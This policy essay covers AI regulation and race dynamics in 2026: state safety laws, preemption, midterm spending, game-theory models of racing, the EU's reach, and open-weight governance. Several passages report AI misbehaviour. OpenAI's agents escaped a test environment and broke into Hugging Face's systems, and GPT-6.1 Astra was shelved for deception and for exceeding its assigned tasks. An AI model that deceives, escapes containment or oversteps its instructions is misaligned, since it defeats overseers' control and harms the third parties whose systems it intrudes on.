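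The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Other parts remained stricter than in California, such as the deadline for reporting incidents, and the state gained an office to oversee developers. Hochul had a reason besides industry pressure, since companies can comply more easily when two large states have the same basic rules. The White House was also threatening states that regulated AI, and a law close to California's made New York a less isolated target.

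In both states, the requirement changed from avoiding a disaster to explaining how the company intends to avoid causing one. The major developers already published such explanations, so this change probably reduced the laws' effect on their behaviour more than any exemption would have.

### The fight over preemption

Many AI companies and investors would prefer a single federal law to a different one in each state. Preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, would give them that. If Congress didn't replace the state laws, developers would also have hardly any AI-specific duties.

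In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. State officials of both parties had objected to it, as had groups worried about children's safety and the rights of musicians and other artists. Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed.

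President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

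The next attempt to override state AI laws offered the states' defenders something in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. It would override a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce.

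The federal draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks covering risks such as a model evading oversight inside the company, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also require an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 does not require such audits, so on this point the draft was stricter than the state law it would have replaced.

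Opponents worried more about what would happen later. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum, because states could not respond to new dangers while the federal rule applied. The group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts to press Trahan on the point. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Its supporters could answer that a state's law binds only companies that do business there, and that three years is not long.

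Congress had passed no general AI law by early December 2026. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Federal preemption of state AI laws has failed four times in a row, counting the executive order, even though well-funded companies and the president wanted it.

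### A test of money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress by giving to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on campaign money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such committees and related groups before the midterms.

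The donors backed opposing sides. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

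*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores lost his bid for the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan.

Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for the companies that opposed the act. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the side that spent more lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Those figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.

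Spending fell sharply after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by the writer Molly White's. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

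Most of the $250 million that news reports often say the technology industry spent on these elections was cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, and White's tracker shows $79 million for AI groups, spread over 68 seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. The Ohio Senate race accounted for more than $64 million of this, all of it from crypto.

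Groups spending AI money also had some successes, though not always for the same cause. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost. Leading the Future would hardly count that as a win for the industry. In North Carolina, Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. A group calling for stronger AI rules then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which she lost.

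### What the results can and cannot measure

Win rates are a poor measure of how much the spending affected elections. Groups put large sums into races that are already close, so their candidates will often lose even if the advertising helps. They can also raise their success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The crypto network Fairshake won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, so its advertised success rate of about 92% is weak evidence of its influence. The political climate also affected results. 2026 was a good year for Democrats and a bad one for the AI industry's image, and the same voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Republicans who won with AI money might have lost without it, and those who lost might have lost by more.

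Measuring the effect of the spending requires an estimate of how the same candidates would have done without it, and nobody has published one for the AI groups.

Money can also change policy without changing an election result. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against the author of an AI safety bill may decide not to write one. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of such spending, and that the groups' defeats have weakened it. The AI groups' defeats may now have weakened their leverage too. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and a member of Congress in a close primary may remember the Bores race better than the one in South Carolina.

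The election also came too late to affect the laws described above. SB 1047 failed almost two years before the New York primary, and Hochul signed the weaker RAISE Act three months before it, in March 2026. State lawmakers would have to pass new legislation to restore the duties that those bills lost, and a new federal law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

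## Does competition between companies and countries weaken the rules?

Companies that lobby against AI rules often argue that the rules would only help their rivals. A developer that spends months on extra tests may lose customers to one that skips them, and a country with strict rules may lose companies to a more lenient one. Legislators who believe this may never adopt a rule. If they adopt one anyway and the argument proves right, the result is displacement, in which business moves to developers that test less or to countries with looser rules.

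### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build their next model carefully or fast. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

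Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for going fast. A fast developer then gets 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, less than the 3 and 0 it would get by being careful. Both therefore choose to be careful, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would work, because going fast never gains a developer more than 1. The developers might welcome the penalty, since each ends up with 3 instead of 1. But they also consider how likely they are to be penalized. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine of 5, the expected penalty is just 0.5, and both still go fast.

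If the regulator can penalise only A, perhaps because B is in a country with no such rule, A is careful and B stays fast. B gets 4 and takes the lead, while A gets 0, less than it got without the rule. This is the usual argument against one country regulating alone, but it leaves out the public, which may still be safer with one reckless developer than with two.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Suppose an accident would badly damage both developers, so that going fast against a careful rival is worth 2 instead of 4. Each developer would then rather be careful if the other is (3 against 2), but would still go fast if the other does (1 against 0). They need a way to check on each other more than they need a penalty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing, and that supporters of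 racing overlook how one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, studied when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

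In the simplest version, where the risk is constant once the leader is ahead of safety research, slowing down together pays better than racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster, g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose, with invented figures, that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.1) and that safety research moves at half their speed (g = 0.5). Slowing down then lowers their profit growth by about five percentage points, so it is worthwhile for them only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 5% a year. The public might want them to slow down at a far lower risk, since in the model the firms lose only their profits in a disaster.

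Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they launch a product. A firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Rules that make companies disclose what they have built internally could therefore reduce the pressure to race even without a large penalty.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90%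 than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in the main analysis. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Someone needs to repeat the experiment, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. People running companies may also behave differently from the participants.

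OpenAI's own policy allows a similar response to rivals. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Leaving a market or following its rules everywhere

Governments can face the same competitive pressure as developers. When a company threatens to move its laboratory or withhold its product, a government that fears losing jobs, investment or access to the technology may relax its rules. Other governments then have a reason to relax theirs, even if all of them would have preferred strict rules everywhere, because none wants to be the only strict one.

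The legal scholar Anu Bradford named an opposing force the Brussels effect. Companies must follow EU rules to sell there, and they sometimes follow them everywhere because making separate versions would cost more. Bradford gives five conditions for this: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions.

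The same EU rule can change a product worldwide, change it only in Europe or keep it out of the EU, depending on the costs and revenue involved. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $2 billion a year in the EU and would have to spend $300 million to comply with a new rule, so it stays. A separate European version would cost it another $200 million a year, while applying the rule worldwide would cost $50 million in extra work and lost sales, so it applies the rule worldwide. If a $5 million filter for European users were enough to comply, it would install the filter and change nothing elsewhere. If it earned only $200 million a year in the EU, it would withhold the product there.

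Rules on training AI models should spread between markets more easily than rules on outputs or particular uses, because hardly any developer would train a large model twice to satisfy one market. Developers can more easily comply with rules on outputs or uses in one region alone, by adding a filter or blocking certain features there. A company could not escape the EU's rules for general-purpose models by moving its headquarters, but data centres, research laboratories and start-ups can move, so governments have more reason to compete over the rules that affect where companies invest.

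### Europe's delayed products

Technology companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to some 180 countries and territories in May 2023. Bard launched there in July, after Ireland's data protection authority asked for more information. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its AI features in the EU, blaming an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act. It released them on European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after American ones.

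Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that it would not offer in the EU its upcoming open-weight models that handle both images and text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU. Splitting the market was easy in this case because it took only a few lines in a licence.

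All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the disputes were mostly about data protection and competition law. The cases show that companies will delay products in Europe, though two of the three were later released there. Threats to leave Europe have been less credible. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

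European governments still worried about falling behind. In a 2024 report on competitiveness requested by the European Commission, Mario Draghi named digital regulation as one of the obstacles facing European technology companies. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus the following year.

There is also weak evidence for the Brussels effect. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document explaining how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. This suggests that a developer finds it cheaper to meet similar rules together. But OpenAI still uses an older internal framework to manage the most serious risks, so the new document may mostly describe what the company was already doing.

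### China as an argument and as a regulator

In Washington, opponents of regulation mention China more often than any other rival. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines) because it did not want to hold back American companies in the race. Yet fears about hacking led the same administration to restrict American models twice in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Competition with China seems to have discouraged the administration from supporting permanent rules more than from intervening.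 Companies then faced restrictions with little warning and few published criteria.

China also regulates its own developers. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect before the EU or any US state had a comparable law in force. Arguing that American rules would leave Chinese companies unregulated means ignoring these rules.

Competition did affect the Chinese rules, however. The April 2023 draft covered research and development, and made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final text exempted work that companies do not offer to the public, and asked providers to take effective measures to improve the data. China was trying to catch up with American developers at the time, and the changes gave its companies more freedom to do so.

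The Measures mainly control content, and a company can meet much of what they require by filtering its model's output. They do not show that Beijing would accept a rule that slowed its most capable developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar debate about slowing down.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, Nolan counted over 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

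The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from doing so alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the work on its Astra model, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not join the pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to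 carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's pause shows that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but not how long it would keep doing so while a competitor pulled ahead.

### The September call

Anthropic changed its position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and said this did not mean halting training. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the call within nine hours of its publication on 12 September.

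Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

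Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. If the evaluators can see models the public cannot, they would address the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The second step is harder, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The third step depends on how far ahead American developers are. Amodei argued that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Some supporters of a slowdown therefore also favour controls on chip exports, partly to protect that lead.

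David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. The companies did have other reasons to call for one. The midterm elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

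The game shows why a public promise is weak evidence that a company will be careful. If a company that goes fast still gets 4 while its careful rival gets 0, promising to be careful doesn't change that incentive, and the company loses little by making the promise. A promise is worth more if each developer would be careful once it trusted the others to be, because then the others only have to believe it. In both cases, inspectors inside the company are better evidence than a social media post because they can report a broken promise. But they cannot penalise the company for breaking it, and a company that lets them in voluntarily could later send them away.

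### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice two weeks after the call, when it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond the tasks it was given without checking back for instructions.

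OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will give up a release for safety while its rivals keep going. But it may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had also already launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so its customers had new models to use in the meantime. A harder test would be whether a developer would hold back a model that worked well, that customers wanted, and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

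OpenAI has since said that it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and in November Amodei published a plan for binding legislation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its push for a global pact between governments after the US midterms, arguing that fierce competition was leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. The EU had not yet persuaded President Trump.

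## What can rules achieve once model weights are free to download?

The companies that called for a slowdown in September keep their strongest models on their own servers, so a government would know where to send inspectors. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single company holds all the copies. Governments can still influence whether a developer releases a model and how businesses later use it, but they have much less control over copies that people have already downloaded.

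### Why a release is hard to reverse

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix weak safeguards, close a customer's account or withdraw the model, and an authority can order it to do so. Developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People can then share copies, run them on private machines that nobody monitors, and remove the model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

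Suppose 10,000 people download a model in its first week and an authority then orders them all to delete it. If 99% obey, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can put it back on the internet. Most rules would work very well with 99% compliance, but here it would do almost nothing to keep the model from being available.

The same features make open models useful. AISI points out that an organisation can run one without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

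### The lag as a time limit

The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so a rule that covers only closed developers can still work for a while. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January, and the law makes its developer restrict access to vetted users. An open model with the same capability will appear around May if open models trail closed ones by four months, or around August if they trail by seven. The restriction delays wide access by about the length of that lag, however strict it is.

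Each new capability starts a new lag before attackers get an equivalent model, so the benefit recurs. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can find and fix weaknesses.

A rule that slows closed developers has a different effect from one that limits who can use their models. If the closed developer in the example reaches the capability in March instead of January, and the open developer still reaches it in May, defenders have two months to prepare instead of four. The open developer would be delayed too only if it depends on learning from the closed one.

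Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months since January. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

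The standard for catching up was lenient. The scores were recalculated many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When its estimated score had to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

Open models may lag further behind closed ones in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. On a version of the index for cyber tasks, the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored about as well as the best closed models had that much earlier.

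Two government bodies had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar in general capabilities to a closed model released six months earlier, and in cyber capabilities to one released four months earlier.

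| Source | Published | General capability | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | not measured |
| AISI | July 2026 | not measured | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | not measured | 6 to 7 months |

All four estimates fall between four and seven months, but they do not show whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber through most of 2025, so the lag shrank by its tests. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly from its average of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

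The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, plausibly because their developers work harder to score well on the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and the index excludes models that outsiders cannot test. But the lag may also be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, as a determined attacker might, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

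AISI also warned against assuming that its result would hold in the future. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and AISI could not tell from its July tests how soon open models would match them.

### Where the EU's exemption stops

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from only two documentation duties. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use, according to the text on the European Commission's website.

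Providers also cannot make money from the model in certain ways if they want to keep the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider loses it by charging commercial users for a separate licence, or by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security. These conditions come from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the AI Office bases its enforcement on them.

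The EU AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk. *Recital 104* states that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse these models from their obligations. But the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 training operations, and Epoch AI estimates that two strong Chinese open models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took only about half that many. Some of the obligations are also hard for open developers to meet. They can test a model before release, but they cannot directly see incidents on other people's computers.

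A separate exemption covers AI systems released under a free and open-source licence. According to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the Act does not apply to these systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the bans, or have transparency duties, for example because they interact directly with people. An open-source tool for screening job applicants would therefore still face the high-risk rules once they apply.

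According to the European Commission, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, and then they need to document only what they changed. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24, far more than a small company would use to adapt a model to its own needs.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a blind spot, because removing a model's safeguards takes negligible compute. Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but thousands of people making harmless changes would then become regulated providers, and the AI Office would have to find them all. Compute is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous. Rules on the finished product may still apply if whoever modified the model sells it.

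An exemption can also influence whether a developer opens its model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this decision as part of a game between a developer and a company that adapts its model. The developer chooses how open to be, and pays a regulatory cost if it is less open than the law requires for an exemption. A closed developer can charge for access, while an open one gets indirect benefits such as a better reputation and does not have to run the model for everyone.

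Suppose, using invented figures, that a strong model would bring in $500 million a year if closed and $50 million in indirect benefits if open. The developer would open it only to avoid regulatory costs of more than $450 million. If a weaker model were worth $60 million closed and $50 million open, the developer would open it to avoid costs of more than $10 million. Qiu and colleagues also found that developers generally prefer to stay closed as their models improve, and that the effect of a penalty depends on how good the model is. Because the EU exemption saves a provider so little, it probably changes few decisions about the strongest models.

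### Control by contract

A developer can also try to control later use through its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% carried permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which software developers wrote for ordinary code. These licences let people use, change and redistribute the licensed material for almost any purpose. Only 21.2% of the models referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

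A separate policy that forbids some uses of a model may conflict with a permissive licence that already grants broad rights. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. US courts have also tended not to enforce terms that appear only behind a link, unless the user had proper notice of them. Alibaba, for instance, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' descriptions and licences do not mention it. A permissive licence may itself be weak, because it relies on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects machine-produced weights.

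A custom licence that includes the restrictions, which about 18% of the models had, avoids some of these problems. The developer would still have to discover a violation and go to court. Enforcement is realistic against a large company with a legal department, and Meta could expect European businesses to respect the licence that withheld its Llama 3.2 image models from them. The prospect of breaching a contract will not deter a criminal. The survey shows how common weak terms are among popular models, but because these are not always the most capable ones, it does not measure how much of the danger is left uncovered.

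### The House report on Chinese models

In Washington, concern about open models is largely about who makes them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). The committees had spent seven months on it, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the leading American systems, and that no American open model competes at that price and performance.

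They compare this with what happened with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that AI models will be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

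Some details support the Huawei comparison. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built its main Cursor model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash's evidence fits the comparison less well. The company said replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about hidden use than as a forecast of how hard the models would be to remove.

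The chairs also say that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of closed models and train their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. If Chinese developers do depend on distillation, closed American developers could lengthen the lag by catching such accounts or by limiting access to their newest models for longer.

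In September, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That developer competes with Zhipu, but a five-month lag is within the range the independent testers found.

Most of the recommendations concern purchasing, disclosure and competition. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve in total, including:

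- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing what a product contains;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

The chairs also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports. Such measures could make American companies less dependent on Chinese models. They would not stop a hacker who already has the weights, and a capable American open model would be as hard to recall as a Chinese one.

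The government had already taken some steps of this kind. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving through Congress (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The administration was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. As of mid-October, there was no general ban (CTB with Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026)).

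### The dispute over restricting open weights

People who want to restrict open models worry most about capabilities that could do serious damage if misused. The House chairs cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the model was running on a private machine, no provider could have cut off the attacker's access.

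Defenders can use the same open models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". That would not affect most open models, but someone would have to decide before each release which capabilities are dangerous. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models so far.

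Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make things worse because, without an approved alternative, people who lose access will turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules, where auditors see less. Restriction also concentrates power. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Countries that cannot train their own models can either adapt an open one locally or send their data to a handful of foreign companies.

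The concentration argument is well supported, but the evidence that use will move out of sight is weaker. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said that their organisations had evidence, or suspected, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that some employees ignore bans, but not how much they would have used the tools without one, so the bans may still have prevented most of the use. The survey also concerned public AI tools in general rather than downloaded weights. Gomes says only that restriction "may" displace risks, and wants openness to continue with checks built into the chips that run the models. Introducing these checks would take years, and older chips would not have them.

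The argument also depends on which country acts. In the ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. If the United States alone banned open releases, the lag between the best closed and best open models would barely change, because Chinese developers make the best open models. American businesses would also have more reason to use Chinese models. If China joined the ban, the lag could grow considerably, but the committee chairs describe open release as deliberate Chinese policy. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so China could change that policy for its own reasons.

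### What regulators can still reach

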